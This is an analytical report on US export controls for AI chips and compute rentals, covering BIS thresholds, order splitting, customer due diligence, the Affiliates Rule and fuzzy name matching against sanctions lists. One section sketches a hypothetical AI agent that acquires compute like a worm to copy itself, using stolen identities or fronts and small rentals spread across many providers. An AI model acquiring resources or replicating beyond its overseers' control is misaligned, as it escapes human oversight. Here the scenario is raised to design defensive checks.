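The words "to or for" extend the rule to indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. The rule clearly covers a Singaporean laboratory that a Chinese retailer hires to train models. It is much harder to apply to a European developer that rents a large cluster and sells model subscriptions worldwide, including to a few firms in Shanghai, because it gives no obvious way to decide how much of the cluster is "for" those firms.

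#### Duties after delivery

Anyone who holds the hardware may need a licence, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. Suppose an operator in Malaysia buys chips to serve a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI company. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", the export-law term for goods changing hands inside a foreign country, even though the chips have not moved. The rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies. It also applies to foreign-made servers containing controlled chips, which the EAR's allowance for small amounts of US content might otherwise have exempted.

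This is also where the rule is most open to legal challenge. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS authority over goods, software and technology, and WilmerHale doubts that this clearly covers a foreign company's computing rentals, which are a service. The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of that doubt if it passed. A government that wants cloud providers to screen customers would do better to get explicit authority over rentals first.

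BIS also claims that part of the restriction already existed in section 744.23, which requires a licence to supply advanced chips "for" a company from an embargoed country. BIS now says that this provision has always covered cases where such a company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises firms in breach to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the advice of 2009 and 2014. For future sales, chips for a data centre well below 12 million TPP can need a licence if a Chinese company is its main user.

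#### What suppliers must find out

Section 744.24 is stricter than the ordinary knowledge standard. The supplier must obtain information about the foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. The information must cover whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. The supplier must also tell the recipient that a later switch to a restricted use will need BIS's permission.

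Lawyers disagree about what happens if a data centre refuses to provide the information. Holland & Knight, WilmerHale and Katten say that BIS will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The National Law Review and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) call the refusal a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. The second reading gives the supplier more room to rely on other evidence, such as an independent audit. On either reading, a supplier that ships without an answer takes a serious risk.

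The duty gives chip sellers a reason to press data centres for better customer records. Sellers have leverage while a data centre still wants more chips, but less once it has all the hardware it needs.

#### Recommender systems and existing contracts

Computing that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system" is exempt because, according to BIS, recommenders do not pose the same threat to national security. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, for example in online shops or on social media. The definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier must file a report with BIS to use the exemption.

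The exemption spares some very large commercial users, but it is hard to police. A customer can run a recommender and train a language model on the same chips, and may be able to switch between them without the supplier noticing. The supplier's report describes the arrangement when it is made, so BIS would also need some evidence of what the customer ran afterwards to enforce the "exclusively used" condition.

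Data centres that were already selling a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies must get a licence within 90 days of the effective date, or by 17 February 2027. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". BIS has not said which existing prohibition these licences would lift. It has not defined "significant volume" either, but A&O Shearman thinks the 12 million TPP threshold is a reasonable guide. The threat of losing future supplies should persuade a growing cloud company, but it matters less to an operator with no plans to expand.

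#### Licences by country

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers within those countries and applies to any quantity. BIS will consider the effect on US security, the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when deciding applications. Suppliers to exempt US-headquartered recipients must file monthly reports that list the parties and their parent companies, the end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity.

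Law firms differ on the source of the licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Holland & Knight presents it as another new requirement of the November rule, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities. A&O Shearman traces it to a separate July 2026 rule that gave the UAE more favourable treatment, and says that BIS will presume approval. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions only the other five countries, which supports A&O Shearman's account. A seller may therefore need a licence for the UAE too, but on easier terms.

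BIS also now requires companies that manufacture and package chips to get a licence, whatever the destination, before handing over certain advanced chips whose designer is neither "approved" nor "authorised". This is in effect an approved-buyer list for chip designers, and it makes it harder for a barred company to bypass chip sellers by commissioning its own chips. The rule also affects friendly countries such as Israel, whose designers cannot qualify as authorised, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

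### What a list of names would add

For the largest Chinese AI developers, a named list would mostly duplicate the November rule. A foreign data centre can already rent them more than 12 million TPP only if it or its supplier gets a licence. Listing the developers would still let BIS set a harsher policy, such as the presumption of denial it applies to Megaspeed. The list would add more in the other cases below, which assume it covers both sales and rentals and has a lower threshold.

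| Rental | November 2026 rule | With the customer on a named list |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Licence needed, case-by-case review | Largely duplicates the rule; could add a presumption of denial |
| Chinese company, 300 H100s in Malaysia | Below the threshold; section 744.23 may apply if the company is the data centre's main user | Licence needed |
| Chinese company, 1,000 H100s in Texas | Apparently outside the rule, which covers foreign data centres | Licence needed |
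| Turkish company with no parent in a restricted country, 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Outside the rule, unless the work is for a company from a restricted country | Licence needed |

The Texas case is the strangest, because a Chinese company that cannot rent a large cluster in Malaysia without a licence can apparently rent one of the same size inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks for rentals there. One argument for the difference is that US officials can inspect a domestic data centre and order it to stop, but they can do so only if someone notices the customer.

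Under the new rule, BIS can act on particular names by sending "is informed" notices, but only when there is an unacceptable risk that the items will end up serving companies from the restricted countries. It could not use these notices against a reckless developer with no connection to those countries.

A provider that checked a customer against a list would still have to establish where the customer's ultimate parent is, as the November rule requires.

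### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP measures the greatest speed a chip could theoretically reach. The formula, which BIS set out in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The result is therefore the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet multiplied by the number of bits in each input. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS uses the speed for "dense" calculations. Manufacturers can advertise double that speed by counting a shortcut that skips zeros.

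An H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 chips, close to TechCrunch's estimate of 750.

Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 B200s reach the threshold. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so a customer would reach the threshold with its fifth rack. The threshold is less than half the yearly allowance per recipient under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, and WilmerHale calls it notably low.

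TPP does not measure memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is larger and faster, which makes it much better at running large models. BIS accounted for this in its January 2026 policy on sales to China by adding the limit on memory bandwidth. The November threshold has no such limit, so it treats 700 H200s and 700 H100s alike.

### Capacity, operations or money

Regulators could base the threshold on the computing capacity a customer controls, the number of operations it has run, or the amount it has spent. BIS chose capacity, which sellers can calculate before delivery from the number and type of chips, and which works for both sales and rentals. Its main drawback is that it doesn't reflect how long a customer uses the chips. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend crosses the threshold, but one that rents 700 for three years does not.

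A customer just under BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP could train a model with 10²⁵ operations in about thirteen months. At that level, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A training run that achieves 40% of the theoretical speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run, performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. With ten times the capacity, the same training would take less than six weeks.

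Counting operations, as Egan and Heim proposed, would catch customers who train slowly. It also fits the reason for the restriction more closely, since a model's abilities depend more on the amount of training than on its speed. But a chip seller cannot use this measure, because the operations happen after the sale. A cloud provider can estimate them from chip-hours, but has to decide when to start counting. A count that never resets will eventually catch any steady customer, including a hospital that has run the same small model for years. A count per training run needs information that the provider may not have. A rolling twelve-month total is a workable compromise.

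Spending is the easiest thing to measure, and a provider's billing department could do it without knowing anything about chips. However, spending depends on prices as well as computing power. At $2 per chip-hour, 750 H100s cost about $13 million a year. If the price doubled in a shortage, a customer would reach a $13 million limit with half as many chips, and if the price halved, with twice as many. Discounts would have the same effect, and a customer's bill may include storage and other services. Spending is more useful as a reason for the provider to ask questions, for example when a new company commits $10 million, whatever it is buying.

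Capacity is the best main test for a list that covers both sales and rentals. For rentals, a rolling total of operations should supplement it, so that a customer cannot avoid screening indefinitely by staying just below the capacity threshold.

The government then has to decide whether the threshold should rise as chips improve. Raising it would keep screening manageable, because a fixed limit, like Egan and Heim's, would eventually cover many harmless customers. But if the concern is the danger of a particular kind of model, the threshold should stay where it is or even fall, because better chips do not make that model safer and better training methods let developers build it with less computing power. Officials could hold the threshold fixed for listed parties, who are few, and raise it for the broader checks on every large customer.

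### Buyers who split their orders

Suppose that each seller must screen orders above 12 million TPP, and that a barred company sets up a front to buy 2,100 H100s. The front orders 700 from each of three resellers. Each order comes to about 11 million TPP, so no reseller has to screen it, but the three orders total about 33 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. If the rule counted each order separately, the front could also buy all the chips from a single reseller by ordering 700 every few months.

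The AI Diffusion Rule had a weakness of this sort. It relied on small buyers to tell BIS when they reached their yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP. Suppliers had to notify BIS in advance only of shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. That is about 200 H100s. A buyer could have taken its whole allowance in nine smaller shipments without any advance notice to BIS, and a dishonest buyer could then have kept buying without reporting that it had reached the limit.

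The November rule adds up capacity at linked sites, but not rentals from unconnected companies. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of three independent providers, and no provider's rentals to it would reach the threshold. A single provider could also disconnect its sites so that their capacity is not added up. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep computing for customers from the restricted countries separate from their other computing.

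Splitting orders among suppliers is much more useful for purchases than for rentals. A buyer can put chips from three resellers in the same building and connect them into one cluster, losing only some convenience. Rented chips stay where they are, and training a large model across three unconnected data centres is slow and technically difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model is easier to divide, since each site can answer different users. A threshold per provider is therefore a tolerable way to restrict training on rented chips, but a poor way to restrict purchases or the large-scale running of models.

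The cheapest remedy for purchases is to separate the name check from the more expensive investigation of ownership and purpose. Looking up a name costs very little compared with the price of a server, so sellers could do it for every sale of data-centre AI chips, even of a single server, and save the full investigation for large customers. A blacklisted company buying under its own name would then gain nothing by splitting its order. A front company would still benefit from doing so, because its name is not on the list and only the full investigation might expose it.

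To catch front companies, the threshold for that investigation should apply to the total that a buyer and its affiliates have obtained over the past year. Each seller can add up its own sales, but only a government or a shared system can add up sales by different sellers. BIS will soon have much of the necessary data for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where suppliers must either apply for a licence or file monthly reports. It will have less for countries such as Germany and Japan, where most sales require neither.

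Until someone can add up those totals, sellers could require each large buyer to sign a declaration of how much compute it has bought or rented elsewhere in the past year. A dishonest buyer would lie, but prosecutors would find it easier to prove that a signed figure was false than that a buyer had split its orders to avoid a check.

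## Finding out who the customer is and who owns it

A barred company can buy through a front whose name is on no blacklist. To identify the barred company, the seller has to find out who runs and owns the front and where the chips will go. Sellers now do only some of this. Avellar and Grunewald report that chip exporters mostly collect documents with a customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and that only some exporters check these against a local business register.

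### What to collect and how to check it

Egan and Heim adapted banks' requirements into a list of questions compute providers might ask large customers. Avellar and Grunewald drew up a similar list for chip exporters to use in high-risk cases. The table combines both lists and adds ways to check the answers.

| What to collect | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Legal name, legal form, registration or tax number, registered address, founding documents | Get the entry directly from the company register |
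| Directors, board members and senior managers | Compare with the register and with identity documents |
| Parent companies, subsidiaries and every significant shareholder, with percentages | Look up each company in its own country's register |
| Beneficial owners: full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address, identity number | Passport or identity card; ownership register where the seller has access |
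| Sites where the chips will run | Lease, power contract, confirmation from the data centre, visit |
| Intended use | Accounts, annual reports, staff and past business |

A seller could work through it in this order:

1. Get the customer's register entry straight from the register, because a customer can forge a copy.
2. Ask for a chart of the owners, with percentages, up to the people at the top. Look up each company on the chart.
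3. Compare all the names and addresses found so far with the barred-buyer list.
4. Ask what the customer will do with the compute and where, and test the answer against its business and premises.
5. Have a named officer of the customer sign a statement that the answers are true.
6. Repeat the checks if the owners change or the customer's use stops fitting its story, for example if usage looks like training when the customer said it would only run finished models.

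Egan and Heim expected customers to have their ownership information ready because banks also ask for it. An honest company therefore has little reason to take long to provide it.

The fourth step looks the weakest. Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business as a low-effectiveness check, because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would explain a large order. They would give the job to accredited auditors who know the local records. Premises are harder to fake. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers to get written confirmation from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 H100s need about 2.5 megawatts before cooling,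 and a company with a rented office suite cannot run them. However, even if a genuine data centre confirms all this honestly, its tenant can move the chips out a month later.

The same guidance recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that can supply 10 megawatts or more to such servers. That figure now looks too high, because the roughly 750 H100s that reach the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule draw only about 1 megawatt.

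### What company registers can and cannot show

An ordinary company register can usually confirm that a company exists, when it was founded and where its registered office is. It often names the directors but is much less reliable on owners. Delaware, for instance, does not ask a limited liability company to name its owners when it forms.

Governments created beneficial-ownership registers to fill this gap, but chip sellers can make little use of them. Egan and Heim had hopes for a US rule, due to start in January 2024, requiring companies registered in the United States to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, who controlled them. In March 2025 an interim FinCEN rule exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must report, and they need not name owners who are US persons. The register is also closed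 to the public, so private sellers could not have searched it anyway.

Access in the European Union has also narrowed. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that had opened ownership registers to everyone. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", and member states had until July 2026 to put those access rules into national law. Journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering qualify, and a company can qualify if it is about to do business with another and wants to avoid a link to money laundering or terrorist financing. A seller worried about US export controls doesn't clearly qualify, and would do better to require the customer to supply a certified extract of its own register entry.

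Singapore also restricts access to its central register of companies' controllers to the authorities. The United Kingdom's register is free and public, but it lists shareholdings in bands, and the lowest band covers holdings of more than 25% up to and including 50%. A seller applying a rule that starts at 50% therefore can't tell from the band alone whether an owner in it meets the threshold.

Even full access to ownership registers would not reveal every owner. Registers typically record holders of around 25% or more, so three blacklisted companies with 20% each could own most of a customer without appearing. Many registers also name only the people at the end of an ownership chain, and can miss a blacklisted company in the middle. Some owners also lie or use a friend as a nominee.

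Avellar and Grunewald suggest using commercial platforms that combine corporate filings from many countries and search them for links to restricted companies. These platforms are only as reliable as their data, and Avellar and Grunewald think BIS may eventually need to accredit them. Egan and Heim would add investigations and spot checks by a government team, which seems feasible while few customers use very large amounts of compute.

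### Red flags for advanced chips

BIS lists eleven red flags for sales of advanced chips, on top of its general guidance. They come down to these:

- The customer never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began, or has received far more since.
- It has a home address and an order too large for personal use, almost no presence online, or English and foreign-language websites that differ suspiciously.
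- The supposed end user's address belongs to a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- The installation address is unknown, or the seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The chips are going to a business with no obvious need for them, such as a freight forwarder or a bank.
- The customer shares an address with a listed party, or has a similar one.
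- The buyer's address is in a country for which advanced chips need a licence.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space.
- A customer that rents out compute cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

The purchase-history flags are weak because together they describe most of the AI industry. Demand for AI chips rose sharply after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, would have raised the first flag, but so would Elon Musk's xAI, founded the same year. The flags are more useful in combination. A company founded in 2023 that operates from a virtual office and won't name its parent deserves a much closer look than one with a famous founder and an office full of engineers.

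BIS also treats a customer's refusal to certify its answers as a possible red flag. Small inconsistencies matter too, such as a telephone number from a different country than the customer's stated location. To resolve a flag, the seller should get evidence from someone other than the customer, because a person who set up a fake company could also make up an explanation.

### Buyers that resell chips or rent them out

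BIS advises sellers to ask whether the customer will use the chips, hold them as stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. If the customer plans to resell, the seller should get the name and address of the next customer, and of the end user if the reseller knows who that is. The reseller should promise to follow the EAR and to require its own buyers to do the same.

A reseller that buys chips for stock may not have an end user to identify yet. It could, in good faith, order 1,000 chips in March and find a buyer in June. A dedicated compute scheme could allow such sales only if the reseller identifies the end user before it releases the chips. Resellers may be reluctant to name their customers to a supplier that could then sell to those customers directly. They could instead give the details to an independent auditor, who would tell the supplier only whether the checks were complete.

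If the buyer rents out compute, the seller also has to consider the buyer's customers. BIS suggests a signed statement that the buyer is not giving access to advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Egan and Heim suggest that providers look into subtenants where relevant. BIS's January 2026 terms for selling chips to China go further. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, if the Chinese recipient rents out compute, the licence applicant must verify that model weights (the numbers a model has learned in training) will not go to any end user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. A chip seller would find that very hard to check, since anyone with access to the weights can copy them over the internet.

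A buyer's signed statement has limited value unless the buyer runs its own checks. The seller should therefore ask to see the buyer's procedure and a sample of completed checks, which would also help the seller meet its duties under the November 2026 rule.

### The Affiliates Rule

Once the seller knows who owns the customer, it needs a rule for when a listed owner puts the customer off limits. BIS has traditionally asked whether the customer is "legally distinct" from the listed company. A branch in the same country counts as part of the listed company, but a subsidiary is legally distinct, so the restrictions don't apply to it unless BIS lists it too. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could therefore keep setting up new subsidiaries while officials kept writing rules to add them.

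The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended until 10 January 2027, would replace that standard with an ownership test. It would extend a listing to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties hold a combined stake of 50% or more, directly or indirectly. BIS copied the test from OFAC, which has long applied it to the SDN List.

Suppose Kestrel, a Chinese company, and Heron, an Emirati company, are on the Entity List. The four companies below are foreign and unlisted, and their other owners have no links to listed parties.

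| Company | Owners | Share that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plover | Kestrel 30%, Heron 20%, others 50% | 50% | Covered |
| Wren | Kestrel 60%, others 40% | 60% | Covered |
| Dunlin | Wren 50%, others 50% | 50% | Covered |
| Teal | Heron 40%, others 60% | 40% | Not covered, but a red flag |

Plover is covered because BIS adds listed owners' stakes together, even if the owners have nothing to do with each other. Dunlin is covered because Kestrel owns 60% of Wren, so BIS treats Wren as if it were listed and counts all of Wren's 50% stake in Dunlin. BIS does not multiply stakes down the chain, so it doesn't matter that Kestrel's economic interest in Dunlin is only 30% (60% of 50%). By the same logic, a company that Teal owned outright would not be covered, because Teal itself isn't.

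A covered company faces the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners. If BIS applies a presumption of denial to licences for Kestrel but reviews Heron's case by case, the presumption also applies to Plover. It would still apply if Kestrel held the 20% stake and Heron the 30%.

The seller is liable even if it did not know about the listed owners, although its knowledge affects the penalty. This is much stricter than the knowledge standard behind many of BIS's other controls. If the seller knows that a listed company has a stake but cannot find out how large it is, Red Flag 29 requires it to determine the size, get a licence or find a licence exception. Opaque ownership would then delay the sale, whereas under the old standard it often helped the buyer.

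The End-User Review Committee can exempt particular affiliates from the rule if they pose no significant risk of diversion. The rule also does not apply to parties on the Unverified List or the Denied Persons List, or to American companies, even those that a listed company owns outright. A compute list that covered domestic buyers would have to extend the rule to American companies.

### Ownership, control and headquarters

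A 50% threshold is fairly easy to evade. Wren would escape it if Kestrel cut its stake to 49% by selling the rest to a friendly investor who isn't listed. Minority stakes and shared board members don't automatically put a company off limits, though BIS says they call for closer checks, and the committee can still list such a company by name.

A control test is based on who makes a company's decisions. If Heron owns only 40% of Teal but appoints four of its seven directors, Teal passes the ownership test but fails a control test. Egan and Heim's definition of a beneficial owner, taken from FinCEN, covers anyone who exercises "substantial control" over a company or owns at least 25% of it. The drawback of a control test is that control can rest on a shareholders' agreement, a loan or a family relationship that no seller will see.

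The headquarters test for advanced chips depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* traces the test to November 2023 and reports that BIS has confirmed it still applies despite the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) points out that sellers have to trace ownership for this test too, wherever the customer operates. They are looking for the parent's location, whether or not the parent is on a list. A Shanghai retailer with no listed owners passes the ownership test but fails the headquarters test. Teal passes the headquarters test if it is based in Singapore and has no parent in an embargoed country.

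Law firms have described the headquarters test in the November 2026 rule differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers renters owned or controlled by people or companies in the restricted countries. Katten describes a test based on headquarters and ultimate parents. A Singapore start-up owned directly by two engineers living in Shanghai would need a licence for a large rental on Jones Day's account, but perhaps not on Katten's. Katten's account is closer to BIS's wording. The confusion may come from the separate duty to ask about ownership and control when checking a data centre's customers, which is broader than the licence test.

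For a dedicated compute list, the 50% test would be a sensible automatic rule because a seller can apply it with an ownership chart and some arithmetic. Officials can judge control better than sellers can, since they have access to intelligence and can demand documents. They could list controlled companies by name, and sellers could report any signs of control they come across.

### What the suspension leaves open

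The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025. The United States agreed to suspend it under a trade truce, in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earth minerals. When the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, BIS extended the suspension to match. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again, but the National Law Review expects it to remain a subject of negotiation.

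Until then, the old standard applies, and none of the four companies in the table is off limits merely because of its listed owners. Before the rule, the restrictions on a listed Chinese company did not apply even to its own sales office in Malaysia, unless BIS had listed the office or the seller had information that the goods were meant for the company. A seller still may not supply Wren if it knows Wren will pass the goods to Kestrel.

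The suspension matters less for advanced chips than for most goods because the headquarters test is still in force. Wren's parent is in China, so Wren needs a licence to buy H100s anyway. The suspension does leave a gap for listed companies based elsewhere. If Heron set up a wholly owned subsidiary in Japan, that subsidiary could buy H100s without a licence until BIS listed it or sent notices to suppliers, as long as it did not pass the chips to Heron. BIS closed this sort of gap when it listed Megaspeed's subsidiaries separately, but only for companies that officials already knew about. OFAC's 50% rule still applies to companies owned by parties on the SDN List.

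Lawyers disagree about how much checking sellers can skip during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues. That seems to conflict with the original suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), which suspended all the rule's changes, including those to the part of the EAR that contains Red Flag 29. The practical difference is small for a careful seller, because BIS's older guidance still requires it to resolve suspicious circumstances, and a blacklisted shareholder with a large stake is an obvious reason to ask who will get the chips.

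### The cost of tracing owners

The main objection to the Affiliates Rule is the amount of work it requires from sellers. A seller can look up a name in seconds, but tracing a customer's owners through four countries may take days and still fail. Once the rule returns, a seller will no longer be able to tell from a clean Consolidated Screening List result whether the Entity List applies, because the search tool will not show unlisted affiliates.

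BIS concedes that tracing owners may take more time and money, especially where a listed owner is privately held, but says companies should already be doing it to comply with OFAC's rule and that commercial services exist to help them. BIS may also publish guidance on particular affiliates or add them to the list. It chose 50% partly so that companies would not have to apply two different thresholds, though it invited comments on a lower one.

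The reply is fair for large American exporters, which have had to follow OFAC's rule for years. It is weaker for a small reseller in Malaysia that may never have needed an OFAC compliance programme. BIS's paperwork figures are also a poor measure of the rule's burden. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would avoid 245 licence applications, at about half an hour each, or roughly 120 hours. That estimate leaves out the time spent researching the many customers who turn out not to need a licence.

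The objection is much weaker for large compute sales. A cluster of 750 H100s costs many millions of dollars, so the seller can justify spending a week checking who owns the buyer.

### Accounts opened by AI agents

Egan and Heim briefly raised a different identity problem, in which the customer is an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks without a person directing each step. They imagined a model that, like a computer worm, acquires computing power to copy itself. They argued that providers should make sure whoever gets access to compute is a legitimate legal entity.

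An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot truthfully pass the checks described above. It would have to use a real person or company as cover. It might submit a stolen passport, pay someone to open the account, or form a company online in a place that does not verify founders' identities. Checks on directors and owners would make each of these harder, and interviewing a director live and comparing them with their identity document would help against forged papers. Providers need to know which company is responsible for an order and have a person there they can reach. They should not refuse every order an agent places, because a legitimate company may well use one to manage its cloud account.

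The size threshold is a bigger weakness. Many large models can run on a single server with eight H100s, which has about 1% of the computing power that triggers BIS's November rule. An agent making copies of itself could rent one server from each of a hundred providers and never face a full investigation. The tiered scheme Egan and Heim suggested would help by requiring a light identity check for all cloud accounts and the detailed one for the largest customers. They noted that a 2021 executive order had already told the Commerce Department to require identity checks on people applying for cloud accounts.

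No check at sign-up would stop an agent that took over an existing customer's account, because the provider would already have verified the real customer. Catching the agent would depend on the provider noticing a change in how the account was used or the customer noticing unexpected charges.

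## Matching customers against the list

After identifying a customer and the people and companies behind it, a seller must check whether any of them is on the barred-buyer list. Searching for identical text would miss too many listed parties, because a company's name can appear in different spellings and scripts, or with "Ltd" in place of "Limited". Screening software therefore flags names that closely resemble a listed one, and a person decides whether each match is the listed party.

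### What an entry needs to contain

The software can only check customers against the information the government publishes. The table shows a useful entry for Kestrel, the invented Chinese company from the ownership example.

| Field | Invented entry | Use in matching |
|---|---|---|
| Main name | Kestrel Systems Co., Ltd. | Starting point for the search |
| Original script | A name beginning 红隼, Chinese for "kestrel" | Matches Chinese documents directly |
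| Other names | Hongsun Systems; formerly Redwing Data | Finds the company under an old or alternative name |
| Type | Company | Rules out people and ships with the same name |
| Registration number | Its 18-character Chinese company code | Usually survives a change of name |
| Addresses | Registered office and data centre | Separates it from namesakes, and may expose a related company |
| Dates | Founded in 2019, listed in May 2026 | Rules out older namesakes; fixes when the restriction began |

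An entry for a person should also have a date and place of birth, nationality and passport number.

OFAC's *Release of New, Advanced Format for the Specially Designated and Blocked Persons* (2015) announced a list format that the United Nations developed with the Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks. The format labels each part of a name, so software can identify the family name, and it can carry names in their original script. It also has separate fields for details that OFAC used to put in a general "remarks" column, where software could not easily read them.

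Aliases help to find listed parties but also produce false matches, in which the software flags a customer who is not the listed party. OFAC marks an alias as "weak" if it is likely to cause many false matches. According to OFAC's *Weak Aliases*, a program looks for short names, digits, nicknames, place names and common prefixes, and staff then decide which aliases are weak. OFAC doesn't generally expect firms to search for weak aliases, but firms can use them to confirm a match found another way. A compute list should make the same distinction, because many technology companies go by a few initials.

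A short description of each listed company would also be useful. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) argues that language models can use the kind of context people use to tell apart two men named Stephen, such as where each went to school. An entry for Megaspeed, for example, could mention its cloud business and its former name.

Sellers need a machine-readable feed of additions, amendments and removals. OFAC offers these changes for download as "delta files" through its *Sanctions List Service*. The Consolidated Screening List updates daily at 5 a.m. Washington time, but it depends on each agency to supply an up-to-date file. Users must check the official lists and the Federal Register before acting on a match, according to the International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List*.

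### Cleaning names and converting scripts

The software first puts the customer's name and the listed name into a common form. It changes capitals to lower case, removes accents and punctuation, and expands abbreviations. It may also drop words that many organisations share. According to the International Trade Administration's *CSL Search* (2025), the Consolidated Screening List's fuzzy search ignores "company", "corporation", "university" and similar words, so "Water Corporation" gives the same results as "Water". A misspelling can defeat this step. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes OpenSanctions' own software as particularly vulnerable to errors in a company's legal ending, such as "Lymited".

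Names are harder to match across scripts. A translator could render 红隼 as "Hongsun" by sound or "Kestrel" by meaning. The two share almost no letters, so comparing their spelling will not connect them. The list entry has to include both, or the seller has to compare the Chinese names.

Even conversion by sound can produce many spellings of the same name. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested screening methods on 1,200 invented bank customers based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. An ordinary fuzzy search found every customer who used the exact listed name, but only 69% of those whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman", and 90.5% of those with Turkish versions of Cyrillic names. Adding embeddings, which turn each name into a list of numbers so that related names end up close together, even across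 scripts, raised these figures to 74% and 96%. Embeddings closed a larger share of the gap for Cyrillic names, where the list entries often included the original script, which is a good reason to publish names in their original script.

### Narrowing the candidates

A provider with many customers can't practically compare each one in detail with every name on the list. AI Analytics' *US Consolidated Screening List (trade.gov CSL)* counts 25,660 entities and 31,341 aliases, or about 57,000 names. A provider with 200,000 customers would have to make more than 11 billion comparisons.

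The software avoids comparing each customer with every entry on the list by building an index. It might break names into three-letter sequences and retrieve only entries that share some of them with the customer. "Kestrel" contains KES, EST, STR, TRE and REL. A search for "Kestler" would retrieve it because both names contain KES and EST. The index can also hold registration and telephone numbers, so a search can find an entry that shares a number with the customer even if their names differ.

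The initial search for matches should be broad, because any listed party it misses will never be scored or reviewed by a person. OpenSanctions' software first retrieves a broad set of candidates, then scores them and by default returns at most five.

### Scoring two names

*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Sanction Scanner's *Fuzzy Matching in Anti-Money Laundering Screening* gives the usual way to convert it into a score:

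Similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer name)

Suppose a customer called Kestler wants to rent chips and Kestrel is on the list. Turning KESTLER into KESTREL takes two substitutions, L to R and R to L. Both names have seven letters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71.

*Jaro-Winkler similarity* counts the letters that two names share in roughly the same places, and gives extra credit if they begin alike. The calculation starts with the Jaro score:

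Jaro = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) ÷ 3

Here a and b are the lengths of the names, m is the number of matching letters, and t is half the number of matching letters that are out of order. Two identical letters match only if their positions are close enough. The largest permitted gap is half the length of the longer name, rounded down, minus one. For seven-letter names that is two places. The bonus for a shared beginning is then:

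Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × p × (1 − Jaro)

where p is the number of identical opening letters, up to four.

All seven letters of KESTLER match letters in KESTREL, because the L and the R have each moved only two places. These two letters are out of order, so t is 1. The Jaro score is (7/7 + 7/7 + 6/7) ÷ 3, or 0.952. Both names begin with KEST, so the final score is 0.952 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.048, or 0.97.

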